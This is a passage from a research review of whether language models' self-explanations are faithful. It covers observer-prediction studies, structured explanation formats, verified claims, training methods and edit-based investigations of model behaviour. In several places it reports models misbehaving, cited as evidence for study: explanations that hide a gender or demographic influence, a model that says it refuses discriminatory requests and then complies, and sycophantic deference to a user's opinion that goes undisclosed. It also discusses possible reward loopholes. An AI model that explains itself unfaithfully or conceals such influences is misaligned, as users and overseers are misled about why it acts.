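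Perfect prediction is impossible if the model's own answers vary from run to run. To find the highest achievable score, the researchers ran two models repeatedly on every second case and imagined an observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This observer would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were about 35 percent for both. Random variation therefore explains some, but not most, of the shortfall.

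The variation also makes some explanations impossible for the test to score. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing the first arbitrarily. That explanation may be faithful, but checking whether the choice is arbitrary would take many runs, and the study ran each model only once per case.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

With some explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading" and report rates from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little too strong, because some observers may have been wrong without the explanation too, and in other cases the model may have changed its answer by chance.

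In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue straight into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people, that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people, and that the car should not deliberately hit pedestrians even if they are crossing illegally. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice, citing a principle against actively causing direct harm.

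The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Under the stated principle, the car should again continue straight ahead, but both models chose to swerve and kill the men.

Both models' choices spared the women in both versions, and neither explanation mentioned gender. This suggests that gender affected the decisions, although one pair of cases, each run once, cannot establish a general preference. The explanations are plausible, and someone who read only the first would probably have accepted it as a familiar position in ethics.

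Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similarly incomplete explanation when it predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000. Its long explanation treated her occupation as the dominant factor and did not mention her race or marital status. Yet it predicted that an otherwise identical Black, divorced woman did not earn more than $50,000. Because both features changed at once, the pair shows that the explanation omitted something important, but not whether it was race or marital status. Across the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from difficulty in describing how the relevant features affect predictions, and fewer from hidden bias.

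### Human observers

In all these results, a language model stands in for the person who would use the explanation. Hong and Roth tested both language models and people. They started with yes/no questions that need some background knowledge and created seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four sets came from specific changes to the original questions, such as replacing a key term, replacing "all" with "some", adding a relevant fact, or altering an assumption behind the question.

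Twenty-eight volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, though the paper describes it as a modest improvement. Some of the added confidence may come from seeing the same question a second time. Even so, the explanations could do more harm than good if they make people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

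The language models that Hong and Roth used as judges seemed to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the human participants always had to choose. The table shows how much this matters in one condition, where GPT-3.5 Turbo judged GPT-4's chains of thought on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written:

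| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, out of those it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |

The total rose by 33 points, but accuracy on the questions the judge answered rose by only 4. If the judge had flipped a coin on the extra questions it answered, the total would still have risen by about 17 points. It did much better than that, so the explanations may well have helped. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to make the judge guess the first time as well.

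The participants' written comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. GPT-4 had mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and one participant correctly applied this to a follow-up about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. In another case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how it would judge police officers. That participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

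People did worst when the follow-up altered an assumption. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and in the follow-up, someone had modified the Oscars to the right size, shape and weight. GPT-4 explained its original "no" by citing shape and weight, but also the fact that Oscars are awards, not targets. A reader can't tell which reason was decisive. On follow-ups of this kind, accuracy was 36 percent without explanations and 40 percent with them, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing at random.

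### Observers who do not need the explanation

How well a language model can replace a human observer seems to depend on the task. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, the judge and the participants made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time.

A language model used as the observer may also ignore the explanation and solve the original task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, with and without several kinds of explanation. The explanations were not the classifiers' own, so the results concern the observers more than self-explanation. On several datasets, observers who saw only the task and the category names were right more than 70 percent of the time.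 The researchers had chosen test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so the observers must have made many of the same mistakes. Explanations added little to this accuracy, and it is hard to know whether they were uninformative or the observers hardly used them.

Hiding the category names did not solve the problem. When the observers saw only labels such as "Class_1", the most successful explanation gave the real name of the predicted category. This revealed what the label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked, so it was another form of the leakage problem of 2020.

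Mayne, Kang and colleagues subtract the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with the explanation, so the observer's own knowledge does not count as a gain. This cannot show whether a small gain is due to the explanation or the observer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two steps to compare rationales with feature importances put into words, so its comparison has the same limit.

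The positive results may also depend on the use of tables. Karvonen and colleagues asked five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. With explanations from two ordinary Qwen models, one small and one very large, the observers did no better than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the different tasks may explain the contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their test used unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use, such as the wrong answer that depended on the names "max" and "min", where the cause could be almost anything in the prompt. A patient's record in the tables has at most 13 features, so an explanation that discusses most of them is likely to mention the one that changes.

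### Good predictions and poor counterfactuals

In the earlier study of minimal counterfactuals, also led by Harry Mayne, the researchers concluded that models cannot reliably provide high-quality ones. The later finding that explanations help observers is consistent with this, because an observer can predict most cases correctly without knowing where the decision boundary lies.

Suppose the heart model predicts a high risk for a 60-year-old man whenever his systolic blood pressure is 120 or more. The clinician asks an observer about ten such men, with readings from 90 to 180 in steps of 10. An observer who knows only that the original patient was at high risk, and assumes that age decided it, predicts "high" for all ten and is right about seven. Another observer reads the explanation that the patient's blood pressure was above the healthy range. She takes that to mean 130 or more and is right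 about every man except the one at 120. The explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, for an NSG of $0.2 / 0.3$, or 67 percent.

Now suppose the model makes the same small error about its own boundary, and the clinician asks it for the smallest change that would make the original patient low-risk. It will give a reading just below 130. If it must pick one of the ten readings, it will pick 120, and this counterfactual is invalid. The error made only one of the observer's ten predictions wrong, but asking for the smallest change leads the model to that same reading.

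The two experiments also required different levels of precision. For minimal edits, the models had to choose among exact values of age, floor area or blood pressure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped such numbers into broad categories, so that a patient was "between 40 and 50 years old" and had "normal blood pressure". An observer could do well by knowing that high blood pressure counted against a patient, without having to distinguish 110 from 120.

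## Free text and structure compared and combined

An observer can make predictions from any form of explanation, so simulatability can be used to compare prose with more constrained forms. Hong and Roth made this comparison in a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion weights Wikipedia passages and questions about them, including some that the passages did not answer. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw one question and the model's answer. It then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, once without an explanation and once with one. The study used 1,204 question pairs.

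The free-text explanations were chains of thought and justifications written after the answer. The constrained ones came from a program called MExGen rather than from the models. It changed parts of each passage, measured the effect on the model's answer, and ranked the sentences and words by importance. The researchers then put the top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed template, or had another model rewrite this evidence as a fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

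| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average words (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 31 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 36 |
| That sentence plus its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 45 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Fluent rewrite of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Most important word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 10 |

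Neither free text nor structure was consistently better, since free-text explanations ranked both first and fourth. The study also didn't control for length or content. Length explains little of the ranking, though, because the longest explanations came third and the chains of thought were only slightly longer than the much less useful justifications.

Content is a bigger problem because the prompts printed in the paper's appendix do not show the observer the passage, so any explanation that repeats part of it supplies facts that may answer the next question. For example, one quoted sentence mentions a method the engineer Arthur Woolf invented in 1804 and an engine he patented in 1805, but the fluent rewrite keeps only the patent. An observer could answer a question about 1804 from the quotation but not from the rewrite, and doing so would teach the observer nothing about the model.

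Another test in the study supports this reading. The researchers gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Each model's own chain of thought helped most, but other models' chains of thought were only 0.4 to 5 points behind. Most of the gain therefore comes from information about the passage rather than about the particular model.

The quoted sentences did help more than arbitrary text. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important one. But a sentence that matters for one question may simply be more likely to matter for another about the same passage. How much the quoted sentences helped also depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 was the observer, they added only 3.9 points, while Llama's chains of thought still added 17.9.

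None of the templates includes a prediction of what the model would do if the passage were different. The study therefore compares prose to quoted evidence, but not to predictions that running the model could prove wrong.

### Imposing a format

Researchers can also ask a model for the same kind of explanation with and without a fixed layout. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, borrowed a layout from legal writing and military briefings, where the conclusion comes first. Their prompt has four sections, in which the model states its answer, lists two or three facts from the text, explains how these facts support the answer, and restates the answer.

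They tested this on four models with 12 to 14 billion weights and four sets of yes/no questions, about consumer contracts, hearsay evidence, medical research and financial news. This method averaged 83.9 percent accuracy, compared with 78.6 percent for chains of thought and 80.9 percent when the models gave only an answer. Each set counts equally in the average, although one had 1,000 questions and the hearsay set had only 94. No method did much better than guessing on the hearsay questions.

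Qian and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Without the instructions to state the answer clearly at the start and end, average accuracy fell by 32.9 points. They conclude that the conclusion-first structure is the main source of the improvement. However, accuracy on the financial questions fell to 35 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The removed instructions included the one to end with "My answer is" and a yes or no, so the scoring program may have failed to find an answer in many responses. If so, much of the drop came from unreadable answers, and the structure may have improved the models' judgement less than the drop suggests.

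*Constrained Decoding* (2026) separates these two effects in another setting. Rules that only made answers extractable raised accuracy less consistently than rules that also excluded invalid answers.

Qian and colleagues say little about the explanations themselves, which they score with six pattern-matching rules. They group three of the rules under "faithfulness", including one that counts technical terms and another that looks for phrases such as "based on" and "according to". All six scores correlated with correct answers, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure compliance with the format, and that a response can score well while containing factual errors. They also warn of "persuasive hallucinations", where the professional layout makes a wrong answer more convincing.

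In *BoardSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) checked the content of the explanations. They asked whether particular uses of a development board, a small circuit board for building electronics, were safe. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for the Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but not for the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, whose limit is 5.5 volts. Gemma 3 12B labelled the supply safe for both boards and wrote that it was within their voltage limits, even though the prompt listed those limits.

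Six models with up to 12 billion weights judged 298 cases as safe, unsafe or impossible to decide from the information given. They were tested with and without the manufacturer's rules for the board, and gave either a justification of one or two sentences or a four-step rationale with the relevant rule, the decisive quantity, the comparison between them and the conclusion. Another language model then reviewed 54 responses from each condition and passed those that got the rule, quantity, comparison and conclusion all right.

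| Condition | Correct verdicts, brief | Correct verdicts, four steps | Passed review, brief | Passed review, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 40.8% | 45.4% | 3 of 54 (5.6%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |
| With the rules | 51.4% | 55.7% | 13 of 54 (24.1%) | 7 of 54 (13.0%) |

With the rules available, responses in the four-step format had better verdicts but worse explanations. The difference in explanations is only six responses, which could be chance, and it reverses without the rules. Across both conditions, 16 of 108 brief explanations passed, compared with 13 of 108 structured ones. These totals are only weak evidence that the structure did harm, but they give no sign that it made the explanations more accurate.

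Yang and colleagues state that they cannot attribute the difference to length alone. The four-step rationales were more than twice as long, but they also had to include steps that the brief ones did not. The sample weighted the three correct verdicts equally, although far fewer cases in the full set were undecidable. A model that has to write out every step may also give the reviewer more errors to find.

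Correct verdicts were poor evidence of correct explanations. Among the reviewed responses with the right verdict, 63 percent got the rule, the quantity or the comparison wrong.

Differences between models may help explain why a format helps in one study and not in another. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent on a task whether or not it had to answer in JSON, while the weaker Claude Haiku scored 36 points lower when it had to use JSON. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that structured output made most open-weight models less accurate, and that most of the loss disappeared when they could reason freely before formatting the result.

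All these results concern whether answers or statements about the task are correct, not whether explanations are faithful. If Gemma approved the 9-volt supply because it misread 5.5 as 15.5, an explanation that repeated the misreading would be faithful, but it would fail the *BoardSafety* review.

### A rationale followed by a verified claim

A model can also write free text and then add a claim that a program can check. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) proposes a format in which the model writes a prose rationale and then a short claim, which a program compares with the correct result. In one experiment, the claim is whether a mathematical proof is valid, and Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, is used to check it. In another, the claim is Black's chance of winning a game of Go, and the Go engine KataGo checks it. A verified claim in this format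 is about the proof or the game, whereas a valid counterfactual is about the model.

The program can check the claim but not the prose, so Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to tie the two together in training. They added a small classifier that averages the model's internal activity over the words of the rationale and predicts the program's result from that average. Training then reduces the sum of three errors:

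$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next word, $L_{\text{claim}}$ is the error in the written claim, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ is the classifier's error. The two $\lambda$s set how much the last two errors count. The models were very small, either GPT-2 from 2019 or networks with two to four layers. The researchers looked for three increasingly strong kinds of evidence that the rationale and the claim belong together.

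The weakest evidence is that the classifier can decode the correct result from the rationale. It did so for every Lean proof, and in Go it chose the correct range for the chance of winning, out of ten ranges, 81 percent of the time. Without the added training, the figures were about 51 percent for Lean and 25 percent for Go. The Go baselines weaken this comparison because their classifier was untrained and would have done badly even if the rationales contained the information. The rationales also came from templates, and the Go templates used KataGo's estimate of who was winning, so the classifier may have recovered a result that the text already contained.

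Stronger evidence would be that the prediction changes when the rationale does. To test this, the researchers paired valid proofs with rationales that described an error, and invalid proofs with rationales that approved them. The predictions of a classifier trained on the rationale matched the rationale every time, even when that meant rejecting a proof that Lean accepts, while those of a classifier trained on the proof always matched the proof. So each classifier used the text it was given, but the test covers the classifier's prediction, not the claim the model writes.

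The effect was weaker with ordinary language. On a fact-checking task, the researchers kept the statement fixed and swapped the evidence. A classifier given only the evidence followed the new evidence 46 percent of the time and kept the original label 23 percent of the time.

The strongest evidence is that the rationale causally influences the claim. The researchers saved a model's internal activity over the rationale for one invented problem, substituted it at the same positions while the model worked on another problem, and observed which claim the model wrote. When they substituted the activity after the first of the model's two layers, the model wrote the first problem's claim in 73 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for a model without the added training. Substituting it after the second layer had no effect, because no later layer could use it. This result concerns the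 claim itself, so it avoids the weaknesses of the classifier tests, but it comes from 64 pairs of artificial problems and a tiny network.

The method failed when the models had to write usable prose about computer code. One model received a program for selection sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item. Its claims about running time, memory use and correctness were all accurate, but its prose began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. Other explanations described a test for prime numbers as a binary search, and a simple cipher as a search for palindromes. The prose gave the right running time in about 18 percent of cases, although there were only three options. The classifier, however, identified the correct labels almost perfectly.

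Both can happen because the model still has access to the program while it processes the rationale, so its internal activity at those positions can carry the right label whatever the words mean. Ananthula and Kumarappan raised the weight on the classifier's error from 1 to 10,000, but the prose did not improve, because that error acts on the internal activity and not on the choice of words.

They acknowledge that they deliberately trained the model on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so its irrelevant prose is partly a result of the training data. The experiment does not show that a model trained on accurate explanations would fail in the same way, but it does show that neither a verified claim nor a successful classifier is a reason to trust the accompanying prose.

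### One checked sentence beside two unchecked ones

The clinician could face the same problem with a much more plausible explanation. Suppose the heart model writes:

> I was mainly concerned about his blood pressure. I also took his age into account. If his systolic blood pressure had been 110, I would have predicted low risk.

She runs the model on the edited patient and it answers "low risk". The third sentence has passed its test, but three quite different models could all have written this explanation and passed:

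- One predicts a high risk whenever the blood pressure is at least 120 and ignores age, so the second sentence is false.
- Another is the earlier model that also requires an age of at least 55, so the second sentence is true.
- The last is the earlier model that adds age and blood pressure. It counts a year of age as much as a unit of pressure, so a reader could dispute the word "mainly".

The successful test should therefore raise her confidence in the third sentence only. A single tick beside the whole explanation could lead her to believe the other two as well. It would be safer for the software to mark only the tested sentence and show the result of the run next to it.

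As before, she can turn the second sentence into a testable claim by asking about the same man at 40. "Mainly" is harder to test because she would first have to decide how to compare years with units of pressure.

Comparing the prose with the claims can also catch some errors. In the selection sort example, the prose and the verified claim gave different running times, so an automated check could have flagged the contradiction. It could not have caught the statement about summing a list, because none of the three claims described what the program did. Writing the prose first does not make the claim dependable either. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models give a rationale before a counterfactual, the edits changed the answer no more reliably overall than without one.

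The value of verifying a sentence depends on what the check compares it with. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that explains predictions about patients. For each factor, a language model must copy a quotation from the patient's record, and a program confirms by string matching that the words appear there. This catches invented evidence and saves the clinician from searching the whole record. But string matching doesn't show that the quoted fact affected the prediction, and it doesn't check the reasoning beside each quotation.

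A claim about an edit concerns the model's behaviour. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the prose explanation of Gemma's coding error ends with the names a reader could change to test it. The reader gets a possible cause and a way to refute it, though a successful edit would not confirm every detail of the explanation.

A more drastic solution is to take the decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A solver applies the trial's formal entry requirements, decides whether the patient is eligible, and records the conditions that determined the result. The language model only puts this output into readable prose. The clinician can compare the prose with the solver's record, which shows the actual basis of the decision. But the prose is no longer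 a self-explanation, and the approach works only where someone can write the requirements as formal rules.

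## Training models on checkable explanations

When the clinician runs the heart model on the same patient with a blood pressure of 110, she finds out whether its counterfactual was right. She also gets a correct answer she could use to train the model. Nobody can write a fully faithful free-text rationale for the model to imitate, because nobody knows what it would contain for this patient. But a program can answer "Would your prediction change if his blood pressure were 110?" by running the model twice, and it can do the same for thousands of other patients and edits.

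*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. It keeps the usual training goal and adds a weighted penalty for inconsistency, because a model rewarded only for agreement between its claims and its behaviour could get a perfect score by predicting a high risk for everyone and stating that no edit would change its answer.

Training can also reduce a mismatch between a model's explanations and its behaviour by changing either one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It said it would refuse them, but then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. When the researchers trained only the explanations, another model that read the model's stated rules predicted refusals correctly 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. When they trained only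 the behaviour, the model's failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. Both kinds of training make the explanations more accurate, but only the first teaches the model to describe what it already does.

These rules were in prose, so a jury of language models had to decide whether each response followed them. Pres and colleagues also tested explanations that needed no jury. They taught a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then rewarded it for stating a chance of heads that matched its own flips. On ten coins left out of this second stage, the fit between the stated bias and the bias measured in the model's flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model told the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62.

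### One-word explanations

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* applies the idea to word lists, redactions and counterfactuals. The researchers built examples for the models to imitate by blanking out the words of a text one at a time. They measured how much each deletion lowered the probability of the model's original answer $\hat{y}$:

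$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is the text $x$ without the word $w$. For "I hate waking up early", removing "hate" might cause the largest drop. The word list is then "hate", and the redaction is the text with "hate" blanked out. For the counterfactual, the model replaces "hate" with a word such as "love", which favours its second most likely answer.

These constructed explanations often failed. An explanation passed if the edit changed the model's answer at all, which is a looser test than requiring the answer "unknown". On a sample of tweets, the smaller model's constructed word lists passed only 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the lists it wrote itself. The pass rate for one-word explanations is limited because many texts resemble the review with both "wonderful" and "brilliant", where deleting either adjective leaves the answer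 unchanged.

The researchers trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 of these examples at a time. The table gives the percentage of one-word explanations that passed before and after training.

| Model and form | Sentiment of tweets | Entailment | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, word list | 12 → 30 | 20 → 46 | 25 → 20 |
| 7B, redaction | 10 → 27 | 24 → 36 | 24 → 32 |
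| 7B, counterfactual | 17 → 24 | 8 → 17 | 9 → 25 |
| 13B, word list | 14 → 26 | 18 → 30 | 19 → 28 |
| 13B, redaction | 11 → 20 | 32 → 31 | 15 → 27 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30 → 60 | 24 → 19 | 5 → 42 |

Fifteen of the 18 rates rose after training on explanations. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks mostly did not help, so the explanations seem to have caused the increase. However, the training also changed how the models classified texts. After training on word lists, accuracy on news topics fell from 75 to 53 percent for the smaller model and from 82 to 60 percent for the larger one, although the paper reports no significant drop. If a model's answers have become less stable, removing a word may change them more easily, and the model would then pass more often without giving better explanations.

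The benefits of training carried over best for word lists. When the models could list any number of words, about 45 percent of the trained models' lists for tweets passed, up from about 22 percent. Redactions and counterfactuals showed no consistent gain when the researchers compared explanations with the same number of words. Word lists were also the only form where training on one task reliably helped on another, but the gains were small. Training the larger model on tweets added 7 points on entailment and 4 on news topics.

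Training on one form of explanation could also improve others. After learning to list words from tweets, the larger model wrote better redactions and counterfactuals. The gain in redactions is unsurprising, since listing and redacting both depend on finding the same word, but a counterfactual also needs a suitable replacement. None of these tests included explanations in ordinary prose.

### Rewarding prose for what it mentions

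Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, test prose explanations. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" and ask again. The model's explanation of its second answer should mention "secretly" if the answer changed, for instance from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave the word out if the answer stayed the same.

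Write $I = 1$ if the insertion changed the answer and $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for one explanation is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[M = I]$$

The insertions were either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B in two separate ways. In supervised training, the model learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 prose explanations at a time, and training made the rewarded ones more likely.

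Success was measured with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no facts. Supervised training raised it from around zero to between 0.54 and 0.66, so the models had learned to detect which insertions mattered. But when the models explained their answers in prose, they still failed to mention those insertions, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected the decision. Training on a constrained form therefore did not improve free text in these two small models, and this is the most direct evidence on the question.

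Rewarding the prose worked much better. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. The paper gives the same two figures for yes/no training on hints, so one pair may be a mistake. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all between random words and hints, except that Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words. Rewarding prose also modestly improved the yes/no answers.

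A model can sometimes earn a reward without doing what it is meant to encourage. Cheah and colleagues ruled out the simplest tricks by using equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so that always or never mentioning the insertion would earn half the reward and a correlation of zero. They also checked whether the models were copying large parts of the prompt to make sure they included the right word, and found no sign of it. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention a harmless word, but it also gives the reader less information.

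The researchers detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, which leaves another loophole. A sentence such as "The word 'secretly' makes no difference" would count as a mention even though it denies the influence.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead judged the prose by whether it helped an observer predict the model's answers. They added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to questions, then had another language model read the resulting chain of thought and predict the original model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, trying up to ten times until the observer predicted correctly. Training used the successful versions as good examples and the misleading ones as bad examples.

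In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" without mentioning the user's opinion in its moral argument. After training, it still deferred to the user and answered "no", but it disclosed the deference. It reasoned that it would normally say "yes" and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

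On entailment questions, the share of influenced answers that the observer could identify rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The benefit extended to new cues and new question sets, but barely to cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied related questions, but the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than from better reasoning texts. They saw no transfer between the two kinds of training.

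### Labels that go out of date

Labels made by running a model describe it before training, and training can change the behavior they describe. Cheah and colleagues took their labels from the untrained models. They acknowledge that the trained models may have partly changed their answers to fit those labels, but they did not measure how much. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original model's answers or the trained model's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better disclosure.

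Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept one copy of a model unchanged and trained another copy to explain it, so that the model being explained would not change during training. Strictly speaking, the trained copy was therefore explaining the original model rather than itself. It learned to describe what activates particular internal features, what happens when researchers replace part of the internal activity, and whether removing some input words would change the answer. The correct answers for training came from existing tools for examining networks. For features left out of training, a judge scored the descriptions 76 out of 100, compared with 59 for reusing the description of the most similar known feature.

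Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that labels based on a model's old behaviour can teach it to describe its current behaviour. They trained Qwen 3 8B to complete statements about whether its answer would change if a cue were removed, and what it would change to. The cues were hints on exam questions, first- or third-person framing of moral dilemmas, and the user's stated role in requests that the model might refuse. All labels came from the model before this training, and a penalty discouraged the trained model from drifting from its original answers.

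Some drift remained, so the old label and the new behaviour sometimes differed. In those cases, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for moral dilemmas and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old model better.

Guo and colleagues made some of the labels wrong at random and found that the effect persisted as long as about 70 percent matched the current model. It also persisted when every label came from a Llama model whose labels matched Qwen's only 53 percent of the time, so 70 percent is probably not a general minimum. With the Llama labels, however, the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88 to 69 percent.

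The model also explained behaviour that it learned during the same training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explaining those answers, and it correctly described the effect of hints on 90.5 percent of the questions. These results ease the worry about old labels, but each model was trained and tested on only one kind of cue.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

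A hint in an exam question is an easy target, because the researchers know in advance which words may matter and the model can learn to look for them. Karvonen and colleagues wanted claims about behaviour with unknown causes. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds such behaviour in four steps:

1. It runs the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
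2. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the system collects new responses, and another model applies the fixed question to each one to measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
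4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system keeps only investigations with high scores.

One investigation produced the earlier example of Gemma 3 27B and the function with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator's edits show why a single counterfactual would have been an incomplete explanation:

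| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None ("max" and "min") | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |
| All surrounding code removed | 93% |

Either name alone causes few errors. Adding a comment that describes what the inputs really do hardly helps, and the rest of the code makes little difference.

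Karvonen and colleagues take up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. This gap makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 responses will still differ by 13 points or more in roughly a third of cases. But the gap also excludes edits with moderate effects, so the test questions are easier than many a user might ask.

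The training data used only 10 responses per batch, which makes its labels noisier. The labels were also cheaper. Fees for the investigating model were about $0.90 per investigation, or $26,000 for 28,330 investigations.

### Tools that read the model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features with short labels. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a claim about it was true, either without tools or with up to five calls to one of them.

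The score was the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the prose descriptions.

The tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the prose descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's internal activity mentioned famous streamers, such as xqc,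 so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the conversation.

The comparison excluded tools that alter the prompt or the internal activity, because using them could come close to running the experiment. It therefore shows only that reading the activity with these three tools did not help predict the results of edits.

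### Yes/no claims and open-ended explanations

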